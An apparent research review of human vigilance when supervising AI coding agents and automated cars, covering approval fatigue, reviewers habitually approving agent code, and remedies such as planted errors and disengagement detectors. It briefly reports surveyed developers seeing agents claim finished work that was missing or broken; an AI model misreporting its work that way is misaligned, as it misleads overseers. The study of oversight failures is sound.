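
Supervising an AI agent can mean several kinds of work, most of which differ from supervising a car. The table compares four jobs on the three conditions for passive fatigue.

| Job | Continuous watching | Rare events | Little action | Most plausible problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising a Level 2 car | Required | Yes | Yes | Passive fatigue |
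| Waiting on one long-running agent | Possible, but people can look away | Yes | Yes | Passive fatigue or boredom |
| Answering frequent approval requests | No | Dangerous requests are rare | No | Habit |
| Reviewing large amounts of finished work | No, but it takes long periods of reading | Errors may be common | Few visible actions, much mental effort | Overload or active fatigue |

Waiting on a single agent fits passive fatigue best. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that the longest uninterrupted runs now exceed 40 minutes, about as long as many of the automated drives in the simulator experiments. But people don't have to watch the agent work. One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked, and another did something else and came back to inspect the result. Their situation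 is closer to Level 3 driving automation than to Level 2, except that the agent may not alert them when it goes wrong.

Researchers will find it hard to measure how closely people watch an agent. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) recorded the screens of ten developers using a coding agent, and notes that monitoring time may overstate attention because people can leave a window open while looking elsewhere. To test for passive fatigue, an experimenter could require some people to follow an agent's progress for 40 minutes and let others leave until it finished, then compare the two groups' DSSQ scores and the number of errors they found. No published experiment appears to have done this.

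### Approving command after command

Coding agents often require approval before running a command. Train cabs have long had a similar device, which requires drivers to press a pedal or acknowledge a signal to show they are awake. Bosch and colleagues cite research showing that drivers learn to respond automatically and can keep responding correctly after their vigilance has declined. People supervising coding agents could come to click "approve" automatically in the same way.

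The largest experiment on this comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it.

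Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more requests. This is some of the most direct evidence that people's checking of AI agents declines within a session.

However, fatigue can explain only a small part of the failure. Testers already missed about 83 percent of the dangerous commands that came early, so fatigue could have added at most 12 percentage points to the miss rate later. Most testers seem to have approved requests with little scrutiny from the start, perhaps because they had nothing of their own at risk in a test environment.

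The decline has several possible causes. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the command appeared. Testers who had answered 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers. They had also learned from those harmless requests that the next one would probably be harmless too, much as people in vigilance experiments learn how rare the signals are.

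Researchers could separate habit from fatigue by varying the number of requests and the length of the session independently. One group might answer 50 requests in 15 minutes, a second 50 in an hour, and a third 10 in an hour. If habit is the cause, the first two groups should miss more dangerous commands than the third. If time on the task is the cause, the second and third groups should miss more than the first. Passive fatigue should be strongest in the third group, which has the least to do.

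Anthropic published the experiment to support replacing most approval requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people approve carelessly. Anthropic also reports that real users approve 97 percent of requests and suggests that many do so by reflex. But an approval rate measures only automation dependence, and most of the commands were probably safe.

Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which is a more informative figure. People apparently still examine an agent's proposals when they expect their judgment to matter. The comparison isn't exact, because someone may reject a safe plan just to improve it, but the rejection rate is hard to explain if supervising the agent had left users generally disengaged.

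Over months of use, people also change how they supervise. New users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and more experienced users do so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Digital Watch adds that experienced users interrupt the agent more often when something seems unusual. They may have learned to ignore routine steps and save their attention for suspicious ones. That would resemble the second-best drone supervisor's strategy and would work only if the agent's mistakes were noticeable.

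### Reviewing an agent's code

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes submitted by AI agents to public software projects. Across the group, the approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of each reviewer's history to 36.8 percent in the later half.

Reviewers also made fewer comments on specific lines of code, averaging 1.01 per review among the earliest reviews and 0.79 among the latest. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most. Yu and colleagues think reviewers had got into the habit of approving, because people who had merely come to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely as before.

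A drop in comments doesn't show that reviewers inspected the agents' code less carefully. Reviewers comment when they find something to criticize, so if the code improved, they would comment less and approve more. All four of the main agents received updates during the seven-month study, and Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so reviewers probably didn't become more lenient in general, but better agents could still explain the change.

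The median time between a submission and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This includes the time the code waited for someone to open it, so it can't show whether people read faster or slower. The changes also took place over weeks and months, with nights and weekends in between. Passive fatigue from a single session could not build up across those breaks, although habit could.

The controlled experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* measured error detection more directly. Thirty-six people completed six Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, one of the agent's solutions was correct, one had an error that made the provided checks fail, and one had a silent defect that the checks didn't catch. People had to find and fix the silent defect by reading the code, thinking about the requirements or running their own tests.

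They did so in 27.8 percent of cases in the first round and 51.4 percent in the second. Their physiological arousal declined gradually over the session, so lower arousal did not accompany worse checking. But people saw the results of their first three solutions before the second round, and learning that they had missed a defect probably made them more careful. The experiment had no comparison group that received no feedback, so it can't show whether detection would otherwise have declined.

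In 79 percent of the cases where people missed a silent defect, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. People with more skill in Python found more defects, but those who often delegated work to AI found no more than those who rarely did.

A visible failure seemed to make people check more carefully, but only briefly. They fixed the silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a task with failed checks, and in only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. This fits a temporary return of attention better than a lasting loss of trust, but those 11 cases came from only six people.

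People who fixed the defects also spent more of their time not typing (62 percent, compared with 43 percent for those who missed them), presumably because they were reading or thinking. Taking few actions can be a sign of careful checking in code review, even though it can be a sign of disengagement in a car.

### Low interest without low workload

Many developers seem to find it demanding to review an agent's work. In a survey of 203 developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 83 percent thought agents reduced their workload. Half of all respondents thought so but also rated at least five supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. The most demanding was understanding and reviewing code they had not written. Errors weren't rare, as 41 percent often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken. This work is more like the task of searching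 for badly parked cars in fog than the task of waiting for a red diamond to change.

*The Vibe Paradox* (2026) comes closest to measuring the loss of engagement. In this EEG study, working with a coding agent did not reduce people's cognitive load, but they became less invested in the outcome once they were no longer making the changes themselves, an effect the paper calls "interest atrophy". Losing control of the work is a more natural explanation than low demand, because if low demand were the cause, load should have fallen along with interest. The same explanation could also apply to the drivers using automation in Saxby's research.

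Interest is only one part of task engagement, and interest in a project's outcome may differ from interest in supervising the project. None of these studies of AI agents reports task engagement as the DSSQ measures it, so it is still unknown whether supervising an agent causes passive fatigue, though there is good evidence that people often approve an agent's mistakes.

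## Ways to keep a supervisor engaged

A supervisor who misses mistakes because there is too much to inspect needs less work, but one who misses them because hardly anything happens may need more. May and Baldwin therefore argued in 2009 that anyone choosing a remedy for driver fatigue should first identify its cause. Changing the workload will not make up for lost sleep. According to effort regulation theory, extra demand should help a driver who has stopped trying. Experiments suggest that it sometimes does, depending on the type of demand and its timing.

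### Games and conversation

In 2009, Gershon and colleagues tested a spoken trivia game on ten people. Each person drove a simulator twice for 140 minutes, and in one drive the game started after an hour. The game immediately raised physiological signs of arousal, but this effect faded when the game stopped. People also felt more alert and drove better with the game. They were driving manually on a monotonous road, so the experiment doesn't show that a game helps someone supervise an automated car.

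The type of task matters as well as the amount of demand. Oron-Gilad and colleagues gave 12 professional truck drivers several tasks during simulated drives. Trivia kept their driving from getting worse, but a memory task made them more tired and slowed their driving. A simple reaction task, which was the least demanding of the three and probably almost as monotonous as the drive, made them sleepier.

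Neubauer, Matthews and Saxby (2014) tried games and phone calls in an automated car. Their paper, *Fatigue In The Automated Vehicle*, covers the same 180-student experiment as the later *Fatigue and Secondary Media Impacts in the Automated Vehicle*, but includes task engagement results that the later paper left out. Some students answered trivia questions, and others talked on a hands-free phone about a close call they had once had. They did this for two ten-minute periods, the second ending when the automation switched off. The van pulled out two minutes later.

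Both activities reduced the loss of engagement and the rise in distress, but neither made people brake sooner for the van. Students who were steering also kept a steadier position in the lane.

Matthews describes another experiment with nearly the opposite result. People who answered text messages during automated driving became more distressed and less engaged, yet they responded faster to an emergency afterward than people who received none. Speaking the replies was less unpleasant than typing them and also sped up the emergency response. After manual driving, the same messages slowed people's emergency responses.

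These two experiments fit poorly with the passive fatigue hypothesis. If low engagement causes late braking, the games should have made people brake sooner and the text messages should have made them brake later. For designers, the results also mean that a supervisor's report of feeling more alert is poor evidence that a countermeasure works.

### Whether the extra task distracts

A trivia question may itself distract a driver from noticing the van. The experiments with games and text messages don't show whether this happens, because the emergency came after those tasks had ended. Saxby and colleagues tested a phone conversation just after the driver took over, and it made no difference to braking.

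Other studies measured how people respond to hazards during an extra task. Large and colleagues had people follow another car along a quiet simulated motorway, with and without a talking digital assistant. Drivers kept their lane better and responded earlier to a potential hazard when they were talking to the assistant. Answering Mishler and Chen's eight factual questions also improved hazard detection during an automated drive. Light conversation therefore doesn't have to distract, although both tasks let people keep their eyes on the road.

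Miller suggests that some activities that are dangerous in manual driving may be desirable in an automated car, because they keep the driver alert enough to take over. This suggestion is more convincing at Level 3 than at Level 2, where a driver looking at a phone is no longer supervising the car.

Trivia seems to help mainly while people are playing, which is also when it could distract them. Playing throughout a journey may not help. Atchley reports that a spoken task improved performance when it came near the end of a short, monotonous drive, but not when it lasted the entire drive.

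### Moving seats, cold air and bright light

Physical stimulation gives the driver nothing extra to think about. In *Effects of a Motion Seat System on Driver’s Passive Task-Related Fatigue*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2020) had 20 people each drive for 90 minutes on two days along a quiet South Korean highway. The seat stayed still except in the second half of one drive, when its backrest, cushion and lower-back support shifted every minute, alternately stretching and bending the body. Half of the people had the moving seat on the first day and half on the second.

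People's ratings of passive fatigue rose over the drive by 1.63 standard deviations with the still seat and 0.91 with the moving seat. Their ratings of lost concentration rose by 1.73 and 0.87 standard deviations, respectively. The share of time that their eyes were mostly closed rose from 0.49 to 0.76 percent with the still seat and didn't change significantly with the moving seat. Speed became 11.7 percent less steady with the still seat and 7.3 percent less steady with the moving seat.

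The ratings are the clearest result, but people knew when the seat was moving and may have expected it to help. Lee and colleagues tested the changes in speed and eye closure within each drive separately, but a significant change in only one drive doesn't establish that the drives differed. One of the researchers worked for Hyundai, whose car they used.

More importantly for supervision, the researchers had switched off the car's driver assistance to see how people's own driving changed. The seat therefore relieved the monotony of manual driving. The researchers also did not test how quickly these drivers would respond to a hazard. In an earlier simulator study by the same group, braking times lengthened by 93 milliseconds from the first 45 minutes to the second with an ordinary seat, but not with a moving one.

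Cooler air reduces sleepiness slightly. Schmidt and Bullinger blew air at 15°C onto drivers' faces, which lowered their sleepiness by about half a point on the nine-point Karolinska scale.

*Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations* (Kelley, Hayes and colleagues, 2020) tested light and an added task on 22 US soldiers in a drone simulator. The soldiers watched a map for changed symbols and threats for four hours, with a break halfway. In a second session, some also kept the drone's camera on a target by hand, and others received five minutes of bright blue-green light before the session and again during the break. Neither measure had a reliable benefit, but the three groups had only five, five and ten people, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect.

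The first session is more informative. When four events a minute appeared on the map, accuracy dropped from about 92 percent in the first 15 minutes to roughly 80 percent after half an hour, and stayed there. With 19 events a minute, the same soldiers averaged about 91 percent. This looks like underload, though the analysis of both event rates together found no significant effects.

### Giving back some of the work

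Adaptive automation varies how much of the task the machine does during the work, either on a schedule or in response to the person's state. Designers often propose it as a way for the machine to take over tasks when the person is overloaded. To counter passive fatigue, it would instead hand tasks back when the person has too little to do.

Drone research gives some reason to expect this to work. In a follow-up to Gunn and colleagues' experiment, cited by Wohleber et al., people could use a mouse to destroy each threat they detected, and the vigilance decrement disappeared. Acting on a threat you found yourself may be more engaging than confirming a machine's answer, which didn't hold the interest of the students in the two-hour drone experiment.

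Kennedy (2021) tested whether people noticed an unexpected runway incursion (something on the runway that shouldn't be there) under manual control, partial automation and full automation. People were most likely to notice it with partial automation, which gave them a moderate workload. Detection did not differ significantly between full automation and manual control. This fits the upside-down U, but the experiment used fixed levels of automation, so it didn't test the effect of switching between them.

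Designers also have to choose which task to return to the driver. In the 180-student experiment, people who only steered still braked late, so periodically returning speed control might improve braking more than returning steering would, even if drivers found it no more interesting.

Neubauer, Matthews and colleagues (2010) concluded from three simulator experiments, in *Simulator Methodologies for Investigating Fatigue and Stress in the Automated Vehicle*, that letting drivers decide when to take control does not seem to help. Drivers who most need to take control may be reluctant to do so. A fixed schedule would avoid this problem, but it would sometimes give control to a driver who was half asleep. After each handover, workload can also stay higher for a while, and people may lose track of which tasks are theirs.

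### Rest and rotation

Rest should help a tired supervisor, whichever theory of fatigue is correct, but it won't correct misplaced trust in the machine. Wohleber et al. note that people who monitor systems for a living often get breaks from watching, which may be one reason the declines seen in the laboratory don't always appear at work.

Kelley and colleagues suggest switching tasks at set intervals, because their soldiers' accuracy fell within half an hour. They didn't test switching, and all the soldiers had the same 15-minute break, so the experiment can't show how much a break helps. A fair test would give everyone the same total watching time and vary only how often they stopped or switched tasks.

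Rotation requires a second trained person, and whoever takes over has to learn what the system has been doing. This is easier to arrange in a control room than in a car with one occupant. Aviation may lose the option too if pilots fly alone. In a review of mental fatigue in the cockpit, Hamann et al. (2026) warn that pilots who supervise a highly automated cockpit alone are more likely to lose track of what the aircraft is doing.

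### Planted errors

Vigilance researchers found that people detect rare signals less well than common ones, so one remedy is to make errors more common by planting harmless ones. If a car needs its driver to intervene every two and a half to four hours, a planted event every ten minutes would give the driver something to catch 15 to 24 times as often. The planted events would also directly measure how well the driver is checking.

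The 180-student experiment included a crude version of this. About every ten minutes, a red diamond changed to signal that the automation had failed, which never happened in Saxby's first experiment. Students with automation still braked late, but all of them saw these signals, so the experiment can't show whether they would have braked even later without them.

Planted errors encourage useful checking only if they appear where real errors do and are about as hard to notice. This is difficult in a moving car, where a realistic steering error would be dangerous. It is easier in software, where a system could insert a known mistake into an AI agent's code and remove it after the review, whether or not the reviewer found it. However, reviewers would lose time on planted errors and might start dismissing real ones as tests.

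### Detecting a disengaged supervisor

A system has to detect when to start a game or return control. According to SWOV's *Fatigue in road traffic*, European Union rules require new vehicles to have a system that warns of drowsiness and inattention. But drooping eyelids don't indicate a loss of interest, and a system that looks for poor steering has nothing to measure when the car steers itself.

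Wohleber, who led the two-hour drone experiment, tried to detect passive fatigue from eye movements. Several measures changed as the simulation went on, including eyelid closure, blinking and how long people looked at each area of the screen. Wohleber then built two algorithms to predict people's own ratings of task engagement. The simpler one used eyelid closure and total time looking at the area with the automated tasks. The more complex one also used the share of "cognitive" fixations, which last long enough to suggest that a person is processing what they see, and the frequency of very short "express" fixations.

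The complex algorithm predicted engagement, mainly because of the two added measures. This suggests that how people look at a screen is a better sign of disengagement than how far their eyelids have dropped. But an algorithm that predicts a questionnaire score may not detect when someone is about to miss an error. Kennedy links the eyes to performance more directly, since people with larger pupils were more likely to notice the runway incursion.

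Even an accurate detector of disengagement may give mostly false alarms if people are usually paying attention. Suppose a driver is disengaged for 3 minutes of every hour. A detector that makes one judgment a minute catches 90 percent of the disengaged minutes but wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. In an average hour, it produces 2.7 correct alarms and 5.7 false ones, so about two alarms in three are false.

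A false alarm that only sounds a chime is annoying, and after enough of them the driver will probably ignore the correct chimes too. A false alarm that triggers a handover is worse, because it interrupts someone who was watching properly. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more disengaged drivers, and drivers who trusted the detector might then take the lack of an alarm as a sign that they were alert.

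### Designing for a person who isn't watching

The alternative is to stop relying on people to watch continuously. A game or a moving seat might have kept awake some of the people who fell asleep in Vogelpohl and colleagues' automated car, but designers can't safely assume that either would work for everyone.

The machine must then detect when it is approaching its limits and warn the person early enough to take over. At 100 km/h, a ten-second warning requires the car to detect the problem 278 meters ahead. Ten seconds may still be too short for someone who has to wake up and work out what is happening. If nobody responds, the car has to reach a safe state by itself, as Level 4 requires. Stopping in a live traffic lane may not be safe, so the car also has to find a suitable place to stop.

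A warning helps only with problems that the machine detects, and the car in the opening example did not detect the van. The driver could stop watching only if the car's sensors and software could detect the hazards that an attentive driver would notice. A manufacturer can make this easier by limiting the automation to certain roads and good weather.

Software agents, unlike a car at highway speed, can often wait for a person. An agent can work on a copy of the files and pause before any irreversible action. Its supervisor could then check the work when rested instead of watching it happen, but would still have to find the errors.
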